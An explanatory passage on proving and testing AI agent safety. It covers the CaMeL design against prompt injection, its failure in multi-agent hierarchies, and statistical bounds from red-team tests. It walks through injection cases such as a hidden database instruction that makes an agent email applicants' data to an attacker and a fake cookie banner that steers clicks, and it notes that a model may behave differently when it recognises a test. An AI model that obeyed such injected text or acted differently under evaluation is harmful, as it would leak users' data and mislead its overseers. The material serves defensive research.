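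Checking inputs is not enough if the attacker can write directly into the program's memory. In Patrignani and Garg's target language, memory locations are plain numbers, which an attacker can guess. Their compiler protects each private location with a capability, an unguessable token that a program must present with every read or write. They prove that this compiler meets the criterion.

The criterion does not cover secrecy. Abate and colleagues point out that a compiler can satisfy it and still let attackers read all of a program's private data. A safety property concerns one run at a time, but showing that a program leaks nothing about a secret requires comparing runs with different secrets. Abate and colleagues define stronger criteria that cover secrecy, but these are harder to meet.

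### Running code that the adversary supplied

A web browser runs scripts from strangers, and a phone runs apps from an open store. In both cases, the opponent's code runs inside the system, often with access to valuable data. In *System M*, Jia, Sen and colleagues (2015) developed a logic for proving that such systems are safe. Its two special rules concern code that the prover has not examined.

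One is a rule about confinement, which applies to code that cannot act on its own and can affect shared data only by calling functions that the trusted program gives it. If each of those functions preserves some condition, the code preserves it too, whatever its instructions are, so the prover needs to examine only the functions. For example, if none of the functions can write to memory, the code can't either.

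The other is a rule that if a check shows an unknown program has exactly the same text as a known one, everything proved about the known program also applies to the unknown one.

Jia and colleagues applied both rules to Memoir, a design for protecting services such as password managers. Memoir keeps a service's data encrypted on an untrusted disk. Encryption alone would not stop an attacker from restoring last month's copy, which might make a password manager give out an old, compromised password. Memoir therefore keeps a tag that depends on every request so far, and stores the tag and the encryption key in a protected chip that releases them only to the right software. The proof must show that the service, which may come from an attacker, cannot put the chip into a state where others could read the key. This follows from confinement, because the service can reach the chip only through a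 fixed set of functions. The proof must also show that the service doesn't leak the key itself. This doesn't follow from confinement, so Jia and colleagues assume that the original service doesn't leak the key, and use the identity rule to show that the same service is still running.

### An AI agent with the opponent inside it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a program that sends email. The model is like code from a stranger in that nobody can predict what it will do by reading its weights, but it can affect the world only through the tools. A designer can therefore treat the model and everything it reads as the opponent, and prove something about the ordinary program between the model and the tools.

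The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *CaMeLoT*. It has four parts:

- A privileged language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a plan for the task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
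- A quarantined language model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
- Policies, also ordinary software, allow or block each tool call, depending on its arguments and their recorded origins.

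One plan that Nikolaou and colleagues discuss has three steps: read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send a reminder to that address. Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel. If the message tells the agent to forward the company's files, the agent does not forward them, because the plan contains no such step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the message. If the message instead gives a false address for Bob, the agent follows the same plan but sends the reminder to the attacker. Only a policy can stop this, such as one that blocks messages to addresses taken from untrusted text.

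So CaMeL makes two guarantees. The first is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define for agents as the property that trusted information alone determines the plan and that the agent keeps to it. Untrusted data can decide which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. The second guarantee is that the policies apply to every tool call. Together they amount to a statement of robust safety:

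> For all untrusted data and all replies of the quarantined model, every tool call is in the plan and allowed by the policies.

The argument for this holds whatever the injected text says, so rephrasing the attack doesn't help, but it assumes that the interpreter works as described. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL includes no formal verification, and that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this limitation themselves. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and it recommends a simpler language designed for security. There is therefore a clear reason to think CaMeL is safe against every injection in its class, but no proof like Gordon and Jeffrey's.

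### What the protection costs and what it stops

The usual benchmark for such agents is *AgentDojo* (2024). At release, it contained 97 tasks for an agent with 70 tools, in settings such as an office and a Slack workspace, and 27 goals that an attacker might pursue through injected text. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an unprotected system completed 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

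The loss in performance can be larger in other settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, where one agent hands out work to four specialised ones. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Part of the reason is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any tool outputs. An ordinary agent can look at an output and work out its format, but CaMeL's plan has to specify in advance how to handle it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description to get reasonable results. Some tasks, such as carrying out whatever an email says, don't fit the design at all because the list of actions is itself untrusted data.

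Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each model and each level of protection. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
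| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored zero even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling it robust on that basis, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed, and large-scale red-teaming with such attacks has broken every frontier model it covered. Multi-CaMeL's zeros come from the same 949 tasks, but its design also gives a reason to expect the same result against untested attacks.

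### Safe agents that are unsafe together

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL all exploited the same gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate with three agents. A user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The orchestrator gets the applications from a database agent, summarises them with its own quarantined model, and sends the summary to a notification agent in a request to forward it to Julie. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database, which ends up in the summary. The database agent and the orchestrator still follow their original plans, as CaMeL guarantees. But the notification agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user, and plans an extra step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

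Each agent kept its guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and the notification agent's "user" was another agent passing on text from a database. In Gordon and Jeffrey's system, this would be data of type Un arriving where the program needs trusted data, and the type-checker would reject the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask agents to pass results to one another. Some request will then let the untrusted data influence another agent's plan.

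Multi-CaMeL separates the instruction one agent sends another from the values sent with it. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but not the values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The agents in these experiments had no policies, so the results concern only control-flow integrity. A policy on outgoing email might have blocked the attack on the applicants' data.

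### Checking the plan first, and planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, while the plan is running, so an agent may do most of a long task before a policy stops it. This also makes a policy about the whole task hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example from a company's security team, where every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. This requirement is not a safety property, because no single moment in a run violates it.

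Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It translates the plan into a diagram of states and transitions, then uses a model checker, the kind of program Lowe used to find his attack, to search every path for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the faulty path and tries to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops by allowing any number of repetitions, which may cause CaMeLoT to reject a safe plan but doesn't hide violations. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, because some facts, such as the actual recipient of a message, are known only during the task.

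Other designs change how the agent plans. Fides (Costa and colleagues, 2025) lets the privileged model choose one action at a time but hides the tools' outputs from it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen before each action, but here the privileged model writes one large plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

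### Harm that the guarantee permits

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still try to influence the steps it contains. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this "branch steering". They placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent followed the plan's branch for closing cookie banners and clicked through to the attacker's website, all without violating control-flow integrity. Similarly, an attacker who can edit the job applications may change the description of a candidate in Julie's summary without causing any unplanned action.

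Policies can prevent some of this harm, but people have to write them correctly. A policy that lets the agent email anyone in the company doesn't stop an attacker who works there. For some tools, it's unclear what a policy should refer to. "Send email" has a recipient that a policy can check, but "click at this point on the screen" might log in, delete a file or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues conclude that defences against steering will necessarily be probabilistic for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. They tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of both.

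Automating the policies moves the problem to translating the user's request into a formal requirement, which CaMeLoT can do with a language model. Ordinary software then checks that the requirement is well formed and refers to real tools, but not that it matches what the user meant, so the model checker could prove the wrong property.

CaMeL also offers no protection when the reply itself is the bad event. It treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't block a request for instructions for making a nerve agent, which the model can answer without calling any tool. The interpreter tracks where a text came from but doesn't check whether it is dangerous. To prevent dangerous replies, developers have to rely on the model's training and on filters, since certificates for neural networks cover much narrower claims.

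### A proved handshake and a key installed twice

Some attacks don't violate the proved property, because they use something the formal model leaves out. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to confirm that both know the network's secret and to agree on a fresh session key. A 2005 paper by He and colleagues gave a proof that the handshake was secure. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens described the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which worked against the handshake.

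After the third message, the phone installs the session key and begins to encrypt its data. It combines the key with a packet number that goes up by one with each packet, and the encryption is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key. Wireless messages often get lost, so the access point sends the third message again if the phone's reply doesn't arrive. The standard let the phone accept the repeated message and install the same key again, which reset the packet number to its starting value. An attacker within radio range could block the reply to cause this reset. The phone then encrypted new packets with numbers it had already used, and an attacker who knew or could guess the contents of one packet could work out the contents of another with the same number.

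The proof had established that the session key stays secret and that each side really is communicating with the other. Both remain true during the attack, because the attacker never learns the key and impersonates nobody. The proof modelled how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device starts to use the key, whether it may do so twice, or what happens to the packet number when it does. The handshake was secure as modelled, and the encryption was secure as long as packet numbers didn't repeat, but no proof covered key installation, the step that connected them.

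Device makers could fix the flaw with a software update that stopped a device from reinstalling a key already in use. Vanhoef has said he found the flaw while reading the source code of the OpenBSD operating system, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

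## What a test with no failures shows

No proof yet covers everything a language model might write, so developers rely largely on tests. Suppose testers send a model 520 hostile prompts and find nothing harmful in the replies. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit for it.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a prompt drawn at random from some source produces a harmful reply. A single prompt then passes with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sheet becomes. The conventional limit is the rate at which a clean sheet would have only a 5% chance:

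> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This p is the 95% upper confidence bound. For 520 prompts it is 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174. For 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%, or about one in 701. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would produce no harmful replies.

The equation also has an approximate solution that doesn't require a calculator. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is close even for 20 trials, where it gives 15% and the exact value is 14%.

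In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at well-known reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports recorded a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged across the reports from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

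The exact formula is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also works when some trials fail. For k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.91%. Some researchers instead report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures in 520 prompts, this raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.71%.

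When a test finds no failures, the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to a model's replies to a single prompt, and finds that plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero because harmful replies are so rare. The paper's method therefore steers the model's choice of words towards harmful replies and corrects for the steering, which gives a tighter lower bound that is still rigorous. A lower bound above zero establishes that the prompt can produce harmful replies.

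### What people knew before the test

A 95% confidence bound doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter.

Winkler and colleagues take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, which makes organs easier to see on a scan, and know that it causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start by expecting the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a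 95% chance that its risk is less than five times as high. After the same 167 patients, their 95% limit on the risk is 0.11%.

Statisticians have several standard priors for expressing ignorance, and in this example they give limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. The prior under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely gives nearly the same limit as the rule of three. Under that prior, the probability that n clean trials will be followed by another n clean ones is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so someone who knew nothing else about the model would have to put the chance of another 520 clean prompts at about one half.

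Using the more pessimistic figure can make a decision less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disease was about 2% if the test's false-alarm rate was as high as the rule of three allowed, but about 5% using the statisticians' best estimate of that rate. Similarly, a developer who assumes the worst about an alarm's reliability can dismiss a real warning.

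Prior knowledge is harder to get for an AI model than for a contrast agent. A developer can cite an earlier model's record, but that record is relevant only if both the new model and its attackers resemble the earlier ones.

### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur's paper, a preprint from July 2026, asks how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, the harm rate has some elevated value p. Under the second, it is half of that, which Kaur says is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean sheet under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

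> likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The new odds that the rate is elevated are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate.

Suppose a test uses 520 prompts, and someone initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the elevated rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and seeing no failures lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01% it falls to 49.3%, and at 0.001% to 49.9%. The absence of failures is weaker evidence when the harm is rare, because a rare harm would probably not appear in 520 replies under either hypothesis.

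The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen amount of evidence. To cut the odds tenfold at a 1% rate, for example, n must be at least ln 10 / ln(0.995/0.99) = 2.3026/0.0050378 ≈ 457.1, so the test needs 458 prompts. The second row of the table uses the simpler formula (1 − p)^n, and the other rows use the likelihood ratio.

| What a clean sheet should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
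|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have under a 5% chance of occurring at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the test must cut those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts for a harm with a 1% rate and 92,097 for one with a 0.01% rate.

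Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. A test of that size with no failures cannot even halve the odds that the system produces a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of these rates.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the numbers in the table follow from the two formulas. The harm rates and the ceiling of 100,000 are assumptions. The comparison with a halved rate is also a choice. If the alternative were a model that never produces the harm, the same change in the odds would take about half as many prompts. With different assumptions or a different comparison, a harm ten times rarer would still take about ten times as many prompts.

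### Eight suites of test prompts

Kaur then compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. AdvBench has 520 prompts, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313. The largest suite, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight have more than the 299 prompts needed to make a test with no failures unlikely at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a model would have no failures 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the SafetyBench subset.

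These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites aren't designed to provoke harmful replies. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

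Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, a test using AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and one using the 2,100-question subset has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer may therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% without being able to show that it is lower than the old model's.

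Outsiders often can't calculate even the simple bound. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### No failures against one failure

Kaur also compares a test that finds no harmful replies with a test that finds exactly one. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the test with no harmful replies provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the test with one.

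At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies, and at half that rate about two or three. A test that finds only one therefore also favours the lower rate, so the comparison shows only that finding none is stronger evidence for the lower rate than finding one. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, a single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%. Finding no failures remains the stronger evidence until the higher rate falls to about 0.13%. Below that, a single failure counts for more, 26 times as much at 0.01% and 266 times as much at 0.001%.

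Both hypotheses in this comparison allow some harm, whereas a single genuine failure is enough to refute a claim of robust safety.

### Fewer trials than prompts

All these calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, however, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

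> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how far results within a family go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

Suppose a test has 500 prompts, in 20 families of 25, and the system fails none of them. If the results were all independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.60%. If the correlation within each family, ρ, is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 147, which gives a bound of about 2%. If ρ were 1, the test would amount to 20 trials and the bound would be 14%.

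Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a test with no failures gives a rough approximation. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. In this example it gives about 1.2%, twice the figure for independent prompts. Either way, a test with no failures is weaker evidence when the prompts are clustered than when the same number of prompts are independent.

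Sampling several replies to the same prompt creates another kind of cluster. In the Claude 2 test described earlier, four of 328 prompts produced a flagged reply, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The rate that matters for deployment is the share of replies that are harmful, since users receive replies. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate, because the disclosure says testers scored 1,640 replies but doesn't give the number of harmful ones.

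Repeated sampling is still worthwhile because it shows how reliable the result for each prompt is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using different random seeds and randomness settings. A single reply agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of the prompts, and the majority of three replies agreed with it for 95%. But a majority is a lenient standard for safety, because a prompt that produces harm in nine replies out of 20 still has a safe majority. More replies to the same prompts also give no information about prompts the testers never wrote.

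### A judge that misses harm

In large tests, a program usually decides whether each reply is harmful, and it sometimes misses harmful replies and flags harmless ones. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks against one system. When they read the replies, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

Suppose that a simple judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, and that 5% of attacks produce a harmful reply. Of 1,000 attacks, the judge flags 45 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failures, so only about one flag in seven is correct. If a second judge then checks the flagged replies, and flags 85% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, 57% of its flags are correct. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes, so asking the same model twice with different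 wording may add almost nothing.

A test can record no failures because the judge missed harmful replies, whereas false alarms only add failures. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful replies, the rate of recorded failures is s × p, so the upper bound must be divided by s. For 520 prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64% with the first judge alone. Both judges catch only 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of harmful replies, which raises the bound to 0.75%. Adding the second judge makes reported failures more trustworthy but makes a result of no failures slightly weaker evidence of safety.

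Testing tools can also lose failures before any judge scores them. Noumi and colleagues report that most tools record an attack as unsuccessful when they cannot score the reply, for instance because the model's provider blocked it or it arrived incomplete. They confirmed this in their evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool. Successful attacks are probably overrepresented among such replies, since a provider is more likely to block a harmful reply than a harmless one. If half of all successful attacks ended this way, the first judge's 90% would fall to 45%, and the bound would rise to 1.3%. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting unscored replies separately.

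Dividing by s gives the right bound only when s is known. A tester can estimate s from replies that people have labelled, but the estimate may not hold for kinds of harm missing from those replies. For example, if a judge never detects harmful text in a certain language, a test with no recorded failures gives no evidence about the system's safety in that language.

### One campaign is one trial

A skilled red-teamer reads each reply and uses it to choose the next prompt. Kaur argues that a whole campaign is therefore a single trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before, so 100 failed prompts don't justify the 3% bound that the rule of three gives for 100 independent trials. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one failed campaign still allows a very high chance that another like it would succeed. To add a trial, testers have to start again with a different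 person or random seed and no information from earlier campaigns. Ten failed campaigns run this way would give a bound of 26%.

Even so, one failed campaign can be better evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. What matters is how much more often the method succeeds against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Kaur calls this difference discrimination. If q1 is the method's success rate against unsafe models and q0 its success rate against acceptable ones, then

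> evidence from n failed campaigns = n × log₂[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)] bits.

Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine (3.17 bits). With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%.

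Suppose instead that the method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one with the more discriminating method. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models therefore isn't enough to determine how much evidence a failed attack provides.

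These success rates are invented examples, and measuring real ones is difficult. To estimate q1, testers need to try the same method on a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds against them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The method would then work less well on the tested model than on the control, and the method's failure would be weaker evidence than the formula gives.

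### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that when software failure could be catastrophic, the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the paper's immediate prompt was a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.

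The rule of three shows why testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A 95% bound at that rate requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running independently would still need about 342 years. If the software failed and engineers repaired it, the test would have to start again, because strictly speaking the earlier record applies only to the old version.

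According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software in the most demanding safety functions, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

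Unlike these engineers, testers of language models can run many prompts in parallel and don't have to wait years. Three billion prompts would still be expensive, and it would be hard to write that many without repeating a few templates. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop enlarging their test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

### Inputs from a different source

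Every bound so far applies only to the distribution of inputs that the testers sampled, Q, which may differ from the distribution of inputs in deployment, P. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts in Q are in French and the rest are in English, and that a test of 520 prompts drawn from Q finds no failures. The bound on the harm rate for the whole mixture is 0.57%. If the developer then offers the model only to French speakers, who send the same kinds of French prompt as the test, the harm rate could be as high as 5.7%, because all the harm could come from the French prompts, which make up only a tenth of Q. Q contains no Welsh, so the test puts no limit on the harm rate in Welsh, and testing a million more prompts from Q wouldn't either.

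The French example is an instance of a general rule:

> If no input is more than c times as likely under P as under Q, the harm rate under P is at most c times the harm rate under Q.

The condition about c is an assumption that links the two distributions. Without it, zero failures under Q put no limit on the failure rate under P. With 520 clean prompts, the rule is useful only if c is below 174, because at 174 the bound reaches 100%. Testing more prompts lowers the bound under Q but does not change c. Testers cannot learn c from the test results, because it depends on what people will send after the release.

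For ordinary use, a developer can support such an assumption with records of what users send. Passing several test suites is a poor substitute. Kaur found that, by one measure of distance between sets of prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from real user queries, so a developer can't infer from the two suites what users will send in deployment.

An adversary chooses P and can send the same bad input every time. In the earlier example, where one input in a million is bad, c would then be a million, far above the limit of 174 for a test of 520 prompts with no failures.

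Testers also need a linking assumption when they break a long task into steps and test each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a clean sheet on the steps implies for the whole task. They assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test. They call this the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it.

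## Extrapolating from small tests to deployment

A test of 1,000 hostile prompts with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. If a deployed model receives a billion such prompts, the bound still allows about three million failures. To get a more useful figure from the same small test, researchers have to assume something about how risk grows beyond it. They can assume that the most dangerous single prompts follow a regular pattern or, for long tasks, that an agent must pass through a fixed series of steps.

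### Prompts that almost fail

When a model refuses a harmful request, the log shows a pass, whether the model was almost certain to refuse or did so by luck. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover this missing information by giving each prompt a number:

> The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question.

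Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a harmful reply to one prompt and a 1 in 100 million chance of giving one to another. If testers sample a single reply to each prompt, they will probably see no harmful replies. But someone who sends the first prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Many refusals depend on chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 replies to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest figure, 18%. These results depend heavily on the judge that decides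 which replies are harmful. If every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would still flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests.

Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by steering the model towards harmful replies and correcting for the steering, as in the lower-bound method described earlier. If the steered model writes a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original model writes it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply.

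In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each topic in advance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes less computation because it requires no sampling, but it doesn't count replies that give the same information in different words.

### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues want to predict the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts from a much smaller test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

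> ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.02 has a score of −1.36, so higher scores mean more dangerous prompts.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel family, for which each fixed rise in the score makes prompts rarer by the same factor. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

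> ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

> ln(1/n) = aQ + b,
>
> −ln n = aQ + b,
>
> Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the last line with ln n − b, which is a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test prompts, it assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest score, about two in 1,000 exceed the next highest, and so on. It then fits a straight line through these ten points and extends the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

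For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is 0.001, and that −ln of the highest probability falls by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Since −ln 0.001 is 6.91, the value for 100,000 prompts is 6.91 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.89, and the forecast for the highest probability is e^(−3.89), or about 0.02.

| Number of prompts | −ln of the highest probability | Highest elicitation probability |
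|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

This pattern corresponds to a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4 in the formula. With the misprinted sign, the same values would give the worst of the 1,000 tested prompts a probability of 97% instead of 0.1%.

A small error in the slope matters more the further we extrapolate. If −ln of the highest probability fell by 20% per tenfold increase in the number of prompts, instead of 25%, the forecast would be 1.2% for 100,000 prompts and 16% for a billion. If it fell by 30%, the forecasts would be 3.4% and 44%.

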